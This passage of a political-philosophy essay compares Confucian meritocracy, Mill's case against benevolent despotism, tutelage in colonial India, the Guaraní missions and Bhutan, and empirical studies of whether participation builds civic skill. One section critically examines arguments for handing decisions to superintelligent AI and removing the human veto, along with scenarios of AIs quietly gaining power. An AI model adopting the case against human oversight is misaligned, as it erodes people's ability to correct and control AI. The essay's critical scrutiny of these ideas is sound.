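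The meritocrat can accept that people who don't rule will lose some of the intellectual and practical abilities that politics develops. If ruling is one vocation among many, most people need to know no more about it than a patient knows about surgery. Bai thinks that people can tell whether they are satisfied with their government even though they can't tell which policies would satisfy them. Their satisfaction is a good guide to problems like potholes but a poor one to pensions or the climate, where people may be satisfied for thirty years before the consequences appear. These are the questions for which Bai wanted an upper house.

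Bai also can't really treat ruling as one vocation among many, because he reads Mencius as holding that ruling is the deepest expression of compassion and that people who work only for themselves and those close to them fail to develop their humanity. He puts many doctors, engineers and scientists in that group, because their jobs leave them little time for public affairs. Kim objects that Mencius never calls manual work animal activity, though Bai suggests he does. If Bai's reading is right, people who have no part in ruling miss more than Mill thought.

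Bai answers that the ruling elite is open to anyone. But he concedes that in imperial China, where the examinations were supposed to let anyone rise, a peasant hardly ever reached the ruling elite, and a family might need several generations to do it. The chance of rising may have given people hope, and hope can keep people trying, as it did for the Chartists. Most people in imperial China would still have spent their lives outside government.

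### Confucians who want people to take part

Sor-hoon Tan uses the same standard as Chan but reaches a more democratic conclusion. Ziliotti quotes her as saying that who governs should depend on what best serves people's "material well-being and ethical growth". In *Confucian Democracy: A Deweyan Reconstruction* (2003), Tan draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought of democracy as a way of living together in which people grow by working out shared problems. From this point of view, a family deciding how to care for a grandfather and a village deciding where to dig a well are doing the same kind of thing. If people grow by taking part in the family's decision, they should also grow by taking part in the village's, and in decisions beyond the village.

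Stephen Angle, a philosopher at Wesleyan University, argues that full virtue needs public responsibility. Ziliotti groups him with Tan, saying both hold that citizens need democratic participation to have the chance to cultivate virtues such as benevolence and righteousness. Angle builds on the twentieth-century Confucian Mou Zongsan, who held that even the most virtuous leader must accept legal limits. In *Confucian Leadership Meets Confucian Democracy* (2022), Angle says that a modern Confucian polity has to move from monarchy to constitutional democracy and rethink the role of its leaders.

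The best case for Angle's view is that ordinary kindness can lead to public decisions. Suppose a hospital volunteer notices that many of the sick children come from one street with bad water. Helping them further requires a public decision about pipes. If she has no say in such decisions, her concern has to stop there, however much practice she gets on the ward. Chan could reply that she can still report the water to the authorities. Under a good despot she wouldn't need to, because he would already know and be fixing the pipes. The argument therefore depends on whether it matters that she helps to decide. Angle's view may also be very demanding for busy people, and Angle published a chapter in 2026 called "Is Confucian Active Citizenship Too Demanding?"

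Kim has moved away from this kind of argument. In 2012 he wanted to shift the question from whether people are governable to whether they can be transformed, and argued that ordinary people from different moral communities could learn civility in a democratic civil society. In *Democracy after Virtue* (2018), he told Confucian democrats to face the possibility that people grow best in non-political associations while a few elites make the important decisions. He now defends democracy mainly as a way to coordinate conflicts among people who disagree about morality. A despot could also coordinate these conflicts if everyone accepted his rulings, but Kim can reply that people who disagree about what is good are unlikely to accept one ruler's idea of it.

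Ziliotti also gives up the claim about moral growth and argues that democracy makes better decisions. Knowledge about a complicated society is scattered among its members, and she thinks more of it gets used when many people share in decisions. This is a good reply to Bell and Bai, whose leaders are able but not all-knowing. It doesn't work against Mill's good despot, who already knows everything he needs to. Of the four, only Angle and Tan still defend something like Mill's claim that people need a share in government to develop.

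### What Singapore can show

Singapore is a useful case because an able elite has governed it for a long time and its people have done well in most other respects. The People's Action Party has won every general election since 1959 and has recruited many of its ministers for their academic and professional records. Singapore holds regular elections with compulsory voting, so it isn't a despotism. But in 2001 the party won 55 of the 84 seats unopposed, so most citizens could not vote. About a quarter of Singapore's citizens are not of Chinese descent, so it isn't simply a Confucian society.

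Mill would expect Singaporeans to be skilled at their jobs, not very interested in public affairs and doubtful that they could influence them. Surveys can measure people's interest and their belief that they have influence, but low scores would have several possible explanations. People might have lost interest because they have little influence, as Mill thought, because they are content, or because they regard politics as somebody else's job, as Bell would say. Some might play down their interest out of caution, since the city's leaders have sued opposition politicians for defamation. High scores would be ambiguous too. A resident who says that the government listens may only mean that it repairs the lifts quickly, which is not evidence about her own judgement. Turnout doesn't help, because voting is compulsory.

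Taiwan and South Korea are a better test of Bell's cultural claim. They share the Confucian heritage, grew rich under authoritarian governments and became democracies from the late 1980s. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, crowds gathered outside the National Assembly that night while its members voted to end it. Active citizenship is evidently possible in a society with that heritage. But the South Koreans who forced the military government to accept free elections in 1987 had learned to organise under that government, which is as much a problem for Mill's argument as the Chartists were.

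Bai reports a different argument from Bell, that democracy is bad for foreign domestic workers in Singapore and Hong Kong, who can't vote, and that officials can do more for them than elected politicians can. This is a reasonable argument for giving officials some independence. But these workers usually live in their employers' homes, where they cook for the children and nurse the grandparents. If their employers would vote against the workers' interests, they have not learned from family life to care even for a stranger in their own home.

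## Rule that claims to prepare people for self-government

Tutelage is rule over people whom the ruler considers unready for self-government, with the stated aim of making them ready. Its defenders want most people to leave national government to others only for a while, whereas Confucian meritocrats want the arrangement to be permanent. If tutelage works, a good despot can develop the people he governs, and John Stuart Mill's argument counts only against despots who stay too long. Mill himself thought it could work and recommended it for much of the world.

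### Mill's exception for peoples he thought unready

In *On Liberty*, Mill allowed despotism over what he called barbarians, as long as the ruler aimed to improve them and actually did so. It was no longer justified once they could improve through "free and equal discussion". In the second chapter of *Considerations*, Mill argued that peoples at different stages need different lessons, and that the best government is the one that teaches the next lesson. He thought that people who had never obeyed anybody must first learn to obey, while people used to slavery would carry out an order when someone they feared was watching but couldn't follow a general rule on their own.

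For them Mill recommended "the government of leading-strings". Its ruler is strong enough to enforce the rules but can't supervise every detail, so people have to do a good deal for themselves. His examples were the Incas of Peru and the Jesuits of Paraguay. He accepted leading-strings only as a way of gradually teaching people to walk alone. He warned rulers against teaching one lesson in a way that makes the next one impossible to learn.

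In the fourth chapter, Mill argues that despots can cure passivity, although he also thought despotism caused it. He says that people used to submitting to local tyrants would elect those same tyrants. But a king who wants to weaken the local lords has a reason to side with the people, and Mill thought French kings had helped serfs and towns to free themselves in this way. He believed that only a despot or a massacre could end serfdom in Russia, and Tsar Alexander II ended it by decree in the year the book appeared. This benefit depends on the king having rivals, because once he has beaten them, he no longer needs the people to stand up to anyone.

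### A despot who makes himself unnecessary

Chiu and Taylor (2011), in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot*, combine Mill's scattered remarks into a sequence of reforms. At each stage the ruler changes an institution, and people acquire habits they will need as citizens.

1. The ruler imposes peace and makes people work regularly, so they learn obedience and patience. Mill thought even slavery might be excusable here, though only in a very early society.
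2. The ruler replaces slavery or serfdom with small farms on secure terms and fixed rents, and governs by general laws instead of personal commands. Farmers keep whatever they produce beyond the rent, so they learn to plan, save and control themselves. Chiu and Taylor add that such people are harder for a demagogue to stir up.
3. The ruler sides with the people against local lords and joins the villages into one country. People learn to resist tyranny and to care about places beyond their own village.
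4. The ruler invites representatives to advise him without giving them power. They take what they learn home with them, and in time the council can become a parliament.

The second stage fits badly with Mill's attack on the good despot. He argued there that private business exercises the mind only within a narrow range, but he also thought the worries of running a small farm were an excellent education.

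It is harder to see why a ruler would do any of this, because each step brings the end of his power closer. Mill's best answer is that competition may lead a king to give up some power in exchange for allies against the nobles or money from his subjects. Chiu and Taylor find a fuller version of this answer in Kant, who expected wars between states to force monarchs to educate and free their subjects. Each concession would help the monarch at the time, but together they would leave him a constitutional king. A ruler without rivals, as a superintelligence might be, would not face this pressure.

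Mill also hoped for rulers of genius, such as Charlemagne and Peter the Great, but he called them rare accidents. The remaining option was foreign rule by a people he considered more civilised.

### The exception and the British Empire

Mill had a personal stake in the question, having worked from 1823 to 1858 for the East India Company, the trading company that governed much of India until Parliament took away its authority. In *Considerations* he defended government by a similar body of trained officials whom British voters couldn't pressure.

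Chiu and Taylor report the main criticisms. Uday Singh Mehta argues that Mill put progress ahead of consent and so overlooked how exploitative the empire was. Jennifer Pitts argues that he avoided asking whether colonial rule is inherently prone to abuse. Margaret Kohn and Daniel O'Neill reply that Mill was more ambivalent than these criticisms suggest. He led a campaign in Parliament to put Edward Eyre, the governor of Jamaica, on trial for his brutality during an uprising there.

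Chiu and Taylor also point to Mill's criticisms of British rule in India. Officials in Bengal mistook the zamindars, who were hereditary rent collectors, for landowners and gave them the rights of landlords. This left the peasants supporting a class that did nothing for the land. Mill wrote that one people can keep another as a "human cattle farm" but can't really govern it, so he wanted to leave governing India to professionals.

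Mill wasn't complacent about the empire, but his example from Bengal supports his critics. If officials who meant well could misunderstand Bengal so badly, they were in a poor position to judge what Bengalis were ready for. Mill also didn't explain why the professionals would care about the people they governed. Chiu and Taylor note that he relied on competitive examinations, which select for intelligence, and wrote as if they also selected for virtue. In *The Subjection of Women*, he refused to trust husbands with unchecked power over their wives, even though most husbands feel some affection for them. Colonial officials had less reason to care about the strangers they ruled.

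### Kant on ripeness, and who decides

In a footnote to *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant objected to the claim that a nation struggling for its freedom, or a landowner's serfs, were not yet ripe for it. He argued that people ripen only through their own efforts, which they can make only when they are free, so a ruler who withholds freedom until his subjects are ripe will never grant it. Kant admitted that their first attempts would be crude, and usually more dangerous than living under someone else's orders and care. He had no objection to rulers postponing freedom, even for a long time, when circumstances forced them to, but he rejected treating people as unfit for it in principle.

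The argument is too strong as it stands, because freedom can be granted in parts. Mill's advisory council is a bit like letting a learner driver practise on real roads beside an instructor who has their own brake. Kant is right about a ruler who teaches people only obedience for fifty years and then expects them to be able to govern themselves, but his point has much less force against one who hands over control of the village first and then the district.

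A ruler who claims to be preparing a people for self-government sets the standard they must meet, judges whether they have met it, and loses power once they do. Mill's criteria make it easy to judge a people unready, because they can fail either by defying authority, which shows they haven't learned to obey, or by submitting to everything, which shows they are too passive. A ruler who wants to stay can find one of these faults in almost any population. If Mill is right that despotism makes people passive, they will also look less ready the longer he stays. A good despot wouldn't cheat, since he cares only for the governed, but even he has to judge an ability that his subjects have had little chance to show.

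India's experience suggests that the usual signs of readiness for self-government are unreliable. When the British left in 1947, fewer than one in five Indians could read, and Mill would have denied the vote to anyone who couldn't. India gave it to every adult, held its first general election in 1951 and 1952, and has held regular national elections since, apart from a postponement during the emergency of 1975 to 1977. A defender of tutelage can point out that provinces had elected governments from 1937, though only a minority could vote. But many of India's politicians had learned to organise in the movement to end British rule, not through British efforts to prepare them for government.

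### The Jesuit missions among the Guaraní

The Jesuits, a Catholic order, founded their first mission among the Guaraní people in 1609 and eventually ran thirty in what is now Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay. At their height the missions held more than 120,000 people. The priests taught children to read, write and do arithmetic, and trained adults in crafts such as carving and embroidery. The missions also gave the Guaraní some protection from Portuguese slave hunters.

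Critics accuse the Jesuits of keeping the Guaraní in a childlike state. After a century and a half, a few priests still made the final decisions in each town. The Jesuits left because the king of Spain expelled them in 1767, not because they had decided that the Guaraní could manage alone. By the end of the century, the missions had lost more than half their people.

The decline doesn't prove that the Jesuits had made the Guaraní helpless, because the officials who took over could have ruined the towns by themselves. The Guaraní had also shown that they could act against authority when they rebelled after Spain agreed in 1750 to give Portugal the land on which some of the missions stood.

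Valencia Caicedo (2019), in *The Mission*, found a lasting benefit in areas where the Jesuits had been, with schooling 10–15% higher some 250 years after their expulsion. In the 2017 version, Valencia Caicedo compared 578 municipalities by their distance from the nearest mission, allowing for differences in geography and climate. In Brazil, municipalities 100 kilometres closer to a mission had about 0.7 more years of schooling, where the average was about five. Incomes near the missions were also about 10% higher.

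The Jesuits may have picked better places, so Valencia Caicedo looked at missions that they founded but soon abandoned, mainly because of slave hunters. He found no lasting effect there, or around the missions of the Franciscans, another Catholic order that worked among the same people but emphasized teaching less.

These comparisons are useful but not conclusive. According to *When selection trumps persistence*, a study of mission stations in South Africa, research of this kind usually neglects two problems. Missionaries may have chosen better land, and the families who joined a mission may already have differed from those who stayed away. The abandoned missions are a fairly good check on the choice of land, though the raids that closed them may have harmed those areas in other ways. They are a weaker check on which families joined.

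Even if the findings are right, they concern schooling and income, not whether people near the old missions are better at judging public questions or acting on them. Priests ran both the Jesuit and the Franciscan missions, but only the Jesuit ones had a lasting effect, which suggests that the benefit came from the teaching. A despot who opens schools may do people a lot of good, but an elected government can open schools too. The missions failed Mill's test because the Jesuits never let the Guaraní govern on their own.

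### Bhutan, where the king insisted

Bhutan, a Himalayan kingdom of fewer than a million people, is a much better case for tutelage. Its kings did roughly what Mill recommended, starting with the abolition of serfdom in the 1950s. The Bhutan Centre for Media and Democracy (2020) lists the later steps in *An Inquiry into Citizen Participation and Democratic Culture at the Local Level*. The third king set up a National Assembly in 1953, with 105 elected members out of 150. The fourth created district committees in 1981 and committees for groups of villages in 1991. In 1998 he dissolved his cabinet and let the assembly elect the ministers. He gave up the throne in 2006, and Bhutan held its first parliamentary election in 2008. According to the Taipei Times (2008), the new parliament could impeach the king.

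Many Bhutanese didn't want the change, and Kaul (2008) judged that voters would have rejected democracy in a referendum. When the fourth king announced the change, people pleaded with him to stay, because they had peace and growing prosperity. He answered that a country shouldn't be in the hands of one person when nobody can know how able future heirs will be. This is the protective justification, and it would apply even if royal rule had done no harm to his subjects' capacities.

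In 2007 Bhutan's government held practice elections with four imaginary parties named after colours. Only about half of registered voters took part, and Kaul reports that they overwhelmingly chose yellow, the colour of royalty. One registered voter, a housewife, told the South China Morning Post that she wanted the king to rule (*Unwilling voters urge king retain absolute monarchy*). Mill's first condition for representative government was that the people should be willing to have it, and the Bhutanese looked doubtful by that standard.

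Yet they soon started voting governments out, and no governing party has won re-election. One party won 45 of the 47 seats in 2008 but lost power in 2013 to the People's Democratic Party. That party came third in the first round in 2018, with 27% of the vote, as IDSA's *Bhutan National Assembly Elections 2018* records. It returned to power in 2024, in the fourth peaceful transfer of power according to The Diplomat's *People's Democratic Party Wins Elections in Bhutan* (2024).

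Turnout in Bhutan's National Assembly elections fell from 79% in 2008 to 66% in 2013, a decline that the Asian Studies Association of Australia's *Democracy still taking root in Bhutan* (2015) describes as worrying. It rose to about 71% in 2018 and was 65.6% in 2024, according to the Election Commission of Bhutan's *Declaration of Results of the 4th National Assembly Elections* (2024). These rates are respectable by the standards of older democracies, but they don't suggest growing enthusiasm.

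The surveys are mixed too. *Bhutan's positive developments within 10 years of democracy*, in The Bhutanese, reported a 2018 survey in which more than 80% of people said they enjoyed the right to express their views and more than 75% said they could exercise their constitutional rights. These answers may overstate people's freedom a little, since Freedom House described self-censorship in the media that year. The Bhutan Centre for Media and Democracy studied pupils at three schools and found that they knew little about their rights and duties as citizens and felt that nobody consulted them, but they also criticised adults for voting for friends and relatives. Without similar measurements from before 2008, these findings cannot show that people's capacities grew.

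Bhutan's experience could support either Mill or Kant. Mill could say that fifty-five years of preparation made a calm transition possible, while Kant could say that the Bhutanese looked unready until the king gave them power, and that they learned to dismiss governments by doing it. The preparation also included some self-government. *Some Impact of Democratic Politics in Bhutan* points out that people had been electing their village heads for decades, so they may have learned more from running their villages than from having a good king.

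The kings' motives were probably mixed. The Daily Herald reported that the fourth king asked his subjects why they should wait until trouble forced the change on them, at a time when Nepal's monarchy was collapsing after a Maoist war. *Bhutan's unique democracy* (openDemocracy, 2008) describes critics who called the reform a shrewd way to secure the monarchy's future. Either motive fits the theory that rulers give up power under pressure, and neither makes the result worse for the voters. But rulers elsewhere can't be relied on to feel the same pressure or respond to it the same way.

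The king also had a large say in who those voters would be. In the early 1990s, during the fourth king's reign, around 100,000 Nepali-speaking people left Bhutan for refugee camps in Nepal, many of them after the authorities had stripped them of citizenship or forced them out. Freedom House was still reporting discrimination against Nepali speakers a decade after the first election.

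## The case for handing high-stakes decisions to superintelligent AI

Bhutan's fourth king said he was giving up power because he couldn't be sure of his heirs. An AI ruler wouldn't need an heir, and people could test it for years before giving it any power. Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, makes the most developed current case for such a ruler. Defenders of tutelage expect the governed to take over eventually, but Adelstein thinks humans probably won't make most important decisions in the long run, whatever anyone plans, so he mainly wants the right AIs to make them.

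### Virtue, intelligence and speed

Bentham's Bulldog first argues that AIs could be more virtuous than people. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, so their compassion and honesty have fairly narrow limits. Engineers can build AIs with moral aims in mind, and he sees no similar limit on how good an AI could be. He already finds AI models nicer and more reflective than people. If Claude, Anthropic's AI model, were coherent enough to be president, he suspects he would prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. His impressions of current models are weak evidence, because a chatbot answering a policy question doesn't command an army, depend on donors or have to win an election. He accepts that the friendliness of current models could be a facade.

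Intelligence would help with practical problems, such as sharing out the resources of space without a wasteful race, or stopping small groups from destroying a civilisation with future weapons. But he cares most about moral mistakes. Nearly every past society oppressed people for their race, sex or religion, and he thinks it would be very suspicious if ours were the first to avoid serious error. He suspects we are wrong to ignore the suffering of wild animals, and that we may soon mistreat AIs that can feel.

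For this reason he wants AIs that keep doing moral philosophy and change their minds, since AIs that locked in today's values would preserve today's mistakes. He thinks the AIs should act on the moral facts if there are any, and otherwise act like a parliament of moral theories, with seats in proportion to how many people would hold each theory after careful reflection. He guesses that a world run on that compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of a world that got morality right, and that a world nobody steered would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise.

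The gaps are so large because moral theories disagree most about the biggest projects. Some philosophers think the best world has the most total happiness, which might mean an enormous number of lives barely worth living. Others think adding a person improves the world only if that person's life is good enough, so by their standard that crowded world could be bad. A civilisation that filled many galaxies according to the wrong theory could therefore lose nearly everything that matters.

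The argument from speed is that during very rapid technological change, some threats might require a response sooner than any person could work one out. This fits badly with his advice to test AIs carefully first. People would most urgently need an AI's help when technology was changing fastest, which is also when they would have had the least time to test it. He says he is mainly arguing about whether to hand off, not when. But he would allow a handoff to AIs whose alignment is uncertain if the alternative were worse, and people would be easy to convince of that in an emergency.

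### Conditions for a handoff

He would hand over most critical decisions only to AIs that meet six conditions.

1. Alignment: there is strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims. They might have behaved well in important situations where they could have misbehaved, or researchers might be able to work out their motives from their internal workings.
2. Philosophical aptitude: the AIs want to find moral truths and sometimes reach views that people don't hold. Professional philosophers could judge whether they are better at philosophy than the best humans.
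3. No lock-in: the AIs remain willing to change their values in response to new evidence.
4. Coherence: their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons, which isn't true of current models.
5. Intelligence: they are able enough for the decisions they get. Most decisions should pass to them only once they are immensely superior to people.
6. Testing: they have made lower-stakes decisions well, for example by running a company, and have then spent a period advising people on the most important ones.

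Testing resembles Daniel Bell's idea that officials should prove themselves in lower posts before they run the country. It is less reliable for the decisions that matter most. People can soon spot a bad manager from a company's accounts, but they might never find out that a decision about how to settle other galaxies was bad.

Philosophical aptitude is even harder to check, because philosophers don't agree on the answers. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog estimates a roughly 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. In one of his plans, human philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning until some AIs were better than the philosophers, and those AIs would then grade the next generation. The plan relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce, as an ordinary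 chess player can admire a grandmaster's game.

He thinks a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman may be more promising. Developers would train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, see which did best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then put moral questions to the winner. He admits this might fail, because getting morality right may depend on starting from the right intuitions, which a forecasting contest doesn't test. The ladder has a similar weakness, since a brilliant follower of Kant and a brilliant utilitarian might get equally high marks. He falls back on the claim that AIs that merely reasoned like very sharp philosophers would still decide better than people do now. This much more modest claim leaves out most of the value that made a handoff look so urgent.

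### Why he doesn't want people to keep a veto

Bentham's Bulldog compares a seemingly more cautious arrangement, in which AIs advise and people decide, to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. If the AI's judgement is better, in most disagreements the AI will be right and the veto will do harm.

The comparison works for disagreements about facts. But Carlsen and the beginner both want to win the game, while people and an AI might disagree about what to aim for. He accepts this and treats it as a further reason against the veto. People have already corrected the mistakes they didn't mind correcting, so the remaining ones are likely to be those they would fight hardest to keep. He expects people would ignore an AI that told them to spend heavily on the welfare of wild animals. He is therefore asking for a ruler that can do what is right when most people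 oppose it, which is the situation in which Mill's despot ran into trouble.

### Whether people would lose their say

He himself raises the comparison with a benevolent dictator and offers several replies. One is that representative democracy is already a handoff, because voters leave nearly all decisions to the people they elect. That is true, but voters can also dismiss those people. Ideally, he would make an early handoff reversible too, through a legal process like a constitutional convention, so the comparison with democracy depends on how well that process would work.

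He also argues that the quality of decisions may matter more than who makes them. We don't let children vote, and nobody thinks the public has to approve which cancer treatments to develop. He presents this view, held by instrumentalists such as Richard Arneson, as plausible without trying to settle the debate. Children are an odd example for his purpose, because they get the vote when they grow up.

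He also replies with a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system and a large share of resources, while the AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Most people care far more about Earth than about distant galaxies, so both sides could get most of what they want. Nick Bostrom suggested a similar bargain in 2014, with the Milky Way reserved for humans. Of all his replies, this one leaves people the most to do, since they would still have taxes, schools and wars to argue about. But it conflicts with his other reasons for a handoff, because dangerous weapons and fast-moving crises would arise on Earth as well, and the wild animals he worries about live here. He grants that serious moral errors might continue nearby but thinks the compromise is worth it.

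His most unusual reply is that refusing a handoff could disenfranchise more beings than it protects. He expects nearly all future minds to be digital and cites Bostrom's estimate that they could outnumber humans a quadrillion to one. If so, keeping power in human hands would exclude almost everyone. Even if each human loses something real by giving up a vote, he thinks benefiting billions of other beings per human would outweigh that loss. The argument depends on whether AIs can have experiences, which is unsettled, though he needs only a modest chance that they can.

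One reader of Forethought's newsletter, which published the essay, offered a simpler reply. The reader pointed out that the vast majority of people already have no real political power yet still run their own lives, and suggested that they might live more freely than we do now even if a benevolent "Emperor Claudius" (evidently a pun on Claude) ruled the state. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks modern citizens govern themselves in any demanding sense, but it is weaker for people who sit on juries, school boards or town councils. It also doesn't settle whether a small share of power is worth more than none.

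### One ruler, many voters or no decision at all

A handoff could take very different forms, and the simplest is a single ruling AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called such a system a sovereign. It has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad, long-term aims on its own, whereas what he called an oracle only answers questions, and a genie carries out a command and waits for the next one. Bostrom discussed telling a sovereign to do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, or to do what is morally right. In an interview for Forethought's podcast, Adelstein leaned towards the second instruction, though he expected the two to converge.

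He finds a form with no single ruler more promising. Governments would give political rights to digital minds, and because there could be so many of them, they would eventually make nearly all decisions. He thinks this would extend the liberal tradition, as earlier expansions of the vote did. People might also elect AIs to office, an option called "President Claude" in the interview. One of the newsletter's readers doubted that humans would notice much difference between an enlightened AI despot and a republic in which 99% of the voters were AIs.

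Another reader thought the difference would matter to whoever owned the AIs. A company could create voters by copying its AIs and control their votes by rewriting them. Bentham's Bulldog would guard against this by restricting who may build influential AIs, or by requiring leading models from rival companies to agree on a plan before it goes ahead. In the comments he added that AIs controlled by a company wouldn't count as virtuous. The reader answered that a company could make its AIs truly virtuous, wait until everyone trusted them, and then change them. This seems to me the most serious practical objection to any form of handoff, because being good doesn't protect an AI from the people who control it.

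The third form could happen without anyone choosing it. Officials, firms and voters would rely on AI a little more each year until human influence was mostly gone, as *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. Bentham's Bulldog compares a good version of this to the way each generation passes control to the next. He expects that somebody would still have to take specific steps, such as giving AIs control of the legal system, and that people could then check whether his conditions were met.

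Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, gives a reason to doubt that. He separates handing off trust, which means letting AIs reach a position where they could seize power if they chose, from handing off decisions. People can hand off decisions while keeping all their legal powers. A child king's word may still be law, but the Grand Vizier's views are a better guide to whether the kingdom will go to war. In an example Kokotajlo takes from *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write, superintelligent AIs negotiate a treaty with their Chinese counterpart, and the human committee in charge of them raises no objection. Its members had objected before, and each time the AIs patiently explained why they were wrong.

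No one in that story votes for a handoff, so there is no obvious moment to apply the six conditions. Kokotajlo expects the people in charge of AI to hand off trust too early, while doing so is still dangerous, and decisions too late, when human approval mostly slows things down.

### OpenAI's refusal

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, both consider giving control to AI a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). The article also reports that Altman finds people in Silicon Valley increasingly contemplating or advocating it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of November 2026, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much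 smarter than people AI can get* that they would rather never build superintelligence than do so in a way that "surrenders humanity's control over its own future".

Under their proposal, AI companies would agree on the limits together and loosen them as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to Constantin, they don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed, or what would happen to one that didn't.

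Altman and Brockman disagree with Bentham's Bulldog about more than timing. He thinks that once an AI is aligned and wise enough, keeping people in control does more harm than good. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman think even a "perfectly aligned AI" might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding, and that they count this as a reason not to build it. They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. But people can monitor an AI without making the decisions, just as the child king could read every letter the Vizier sends and still sign whatever the Vizier puts in front of him.

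Earlier in 2026, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called a future in which everything is automated "unfulfilling", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. That objection would apply even to an AI that was certain to stay good.

### What people could still do afterwards

Bentham's Bulldog describes what people would lose in a handoff to AI as a say in decisions. He doesn't discuss what would happen to their ability to judge public questions and act on them once AIs did most of that work, though his plan for reversing a handoff would depend on that ability.

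*three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) takes reversal more seriously, because the AIs themselves might hand decisions back if they concluded that the handoff had been a mistake or that they couldn't make themselves trustworthy enough for the next stage. It therefore recommends keeping human institutions in place. It also predicts that people would be busy after a handoff, advising the AIs on subjects the AIs hadn't mastered, telling them what humans value, and trying to become better people by reading and talking to one another.

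A reader replied that institutions can survive formally after their members have lost the skill to run them. Commenting on an AI's proposals gives people practice in judging solutions, but not in devising them, making decisions under pressure or carrying them out. People could go on making sensible comments long after they had lost the ability to do the work, and nothing would expose the loss as long as the AIs did well. The reader concluded that people would have to keep up their skills deliberately while those skills seemed least useful, and left open how they could do it.

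## Does taking part in politics and in decisions at work build capacities?

People who worry that the public would lose its political skills after a handoff to AI assume that those skills came from taking part in politics. Mill, Tocqueville and Carole Pateman assumed this too, and Pateman expected people to get better at participating the more they did it. For a long time nobody tested the assumption well. Mansbridge points out that the students who wrote the Port Huron Statement, the 1962 manifesto that made the phrase "participatory democracy" popular, had never had any political power themselves.

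Jane Mansbridge, who had closely observed a Vermont town meeting, wrote in her 1999 essay *On the Idea That Participation Makes Better Citizens* that she believed taking part in democratic decisions improves many of the people who do it, because that fitted her own experience. But she said that neither she nor anyone else could yet prove it, and she doubted that the usual tools of social science could detect slow changes in a person's character.

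Researchers have found better ways to test the idea since then, mostly by looking for situations in which chance decides who takes part.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

Parents who sit on a school council probably know more about the school's budget than other parents do, but they may have joined because they were already interested in such matters. A difference that existed before people took part is a selection effect, and it can look exactly like an educative effect.

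Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025) measured a selection effect in an Austrian citizens' assembly on wealth inequality. Such an assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen at least partly by lot, who hear evidence, discuss an issue and make recommendations. The researchers compared the participants with volunteers whom the organisers hadn't selected and with a sample of the general population. The volunteers were already more politically engaged than the public and more in favour of redistribution. Anyone who compared the participants only with the public would have attributed part of that difference to the assembly.

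Selection effects also weaken the evidence for Tocqueville's claim about associations. In *Schools of Democracy?* (2009), Tom van der Meer and Erik van Ingen used surveys from 17 European countries, in which members of associations were more politically active than other people. If associations train their members, those who go to meetings and organise things should be much more politically active than those who only pay a subscription, but they were only slightly more active. Van der Meer and van Ingen concluded that associations mostly attract people who are already inclined to politics. This doesn't quite settle the matter, since a member who only pays a subscription today may have run the branch ten years ago. But it removes most of the support that the correlation seemed to give Tocqueville.

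The other difficulty is that nobody has a test for Mill's capacities. Researchers measure what they can get from surveys and electoral registers, usually knowledge, interest, efficacy and turnout, which are only loosely related to those capacities. A typical knowledge question asks which party controls the Senate, and someone can know that and still be bad at comparing two roofers' quotations. Voting is an action, but it takes less than an hour and doesn't require persuading anybody. Interest and efficacy would both rise in a citizen who was turning into one of Jason Brennan's "hooligans". Few studies measure whether people become fairer to strangers, which is where Mill's case was strongest.

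So higher scores are weak evidence that participation builds capacities. Unchanged scores are slightly better evidence that it doesn't, because people are unlikely to become much better at judging public questions without becoming more interested in them or learning more about them.

### What the right to vote does to young people

Voters differ from non-voters in many ways, so simply comparing them can't show whether voting builds capacities. The voting age separates people in a way that is much closer to random. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein held an election on 7 May 2017 with a voting age of sixteen, so someone born on 7 May 2001 could vote, but someone born a day later could not. Parents don't time births with elections in mind, so people born just before and just after the cutoff should be alike on average in everything except the right to vote.

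Researchers call this method regression discontinuity. Since few people in any survey share a birthday, they include everyone within some months of the cutoff and allow for the fact that opinions and habits change with age anyway. Leininger, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Coming of voting age*, used this equation, with the symbols slightly simplified here:

$$y = a + \tau D + b_1 x + b_2 D x + e$$

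Here *y* is a person's answer to a survey question, such as how interested they are in politics, and *x* is the number of days by which they are above voting age on election day, which is negative for people who are too young. *D* is 1 for people who may vote and 0 for everyone else. The *b*₁ term describes how answers change with age among those who are too young, the *b*₂ term lets that trend differ among those who are old enough, and *e* is everything else that affects the answer. The important number is *τ*, the size of the jump in answers at voting age, which is zero if the right to vote makes no difference.

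Holbein and Rangel (2020), in *Does voting have upstream and downstream consequences?*, applied this method to large surveys in Brazil and the United States. They looked at young people's political interest, memberships, social awareness and political knowledge before the election and in the months and years after it. Getting the right to vote raised turnout a lot, and so did becoming subject to Brazil's compulsory voting law, but neither measurably changed these forms of engagement. The samples were large enough to rule out all but small effects.

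In *Is Voting Transformative?*, Holbein, Rangel and colleagues (2023) added a very large survey of young Americans to the evidence, then pooled all the studies that could separate the effect of voting from existing differences between voters and non-voters. People who had been induced to vote were "(precisely) no different" from otherwise similar people, however they had been mobilised. In *A Test for the Rational Ignorance Hypothesis*, de Leon and Rizzi (2013) had also found, using a survey in Brazil, that voting did not increase political knowledge or how much information people took in.

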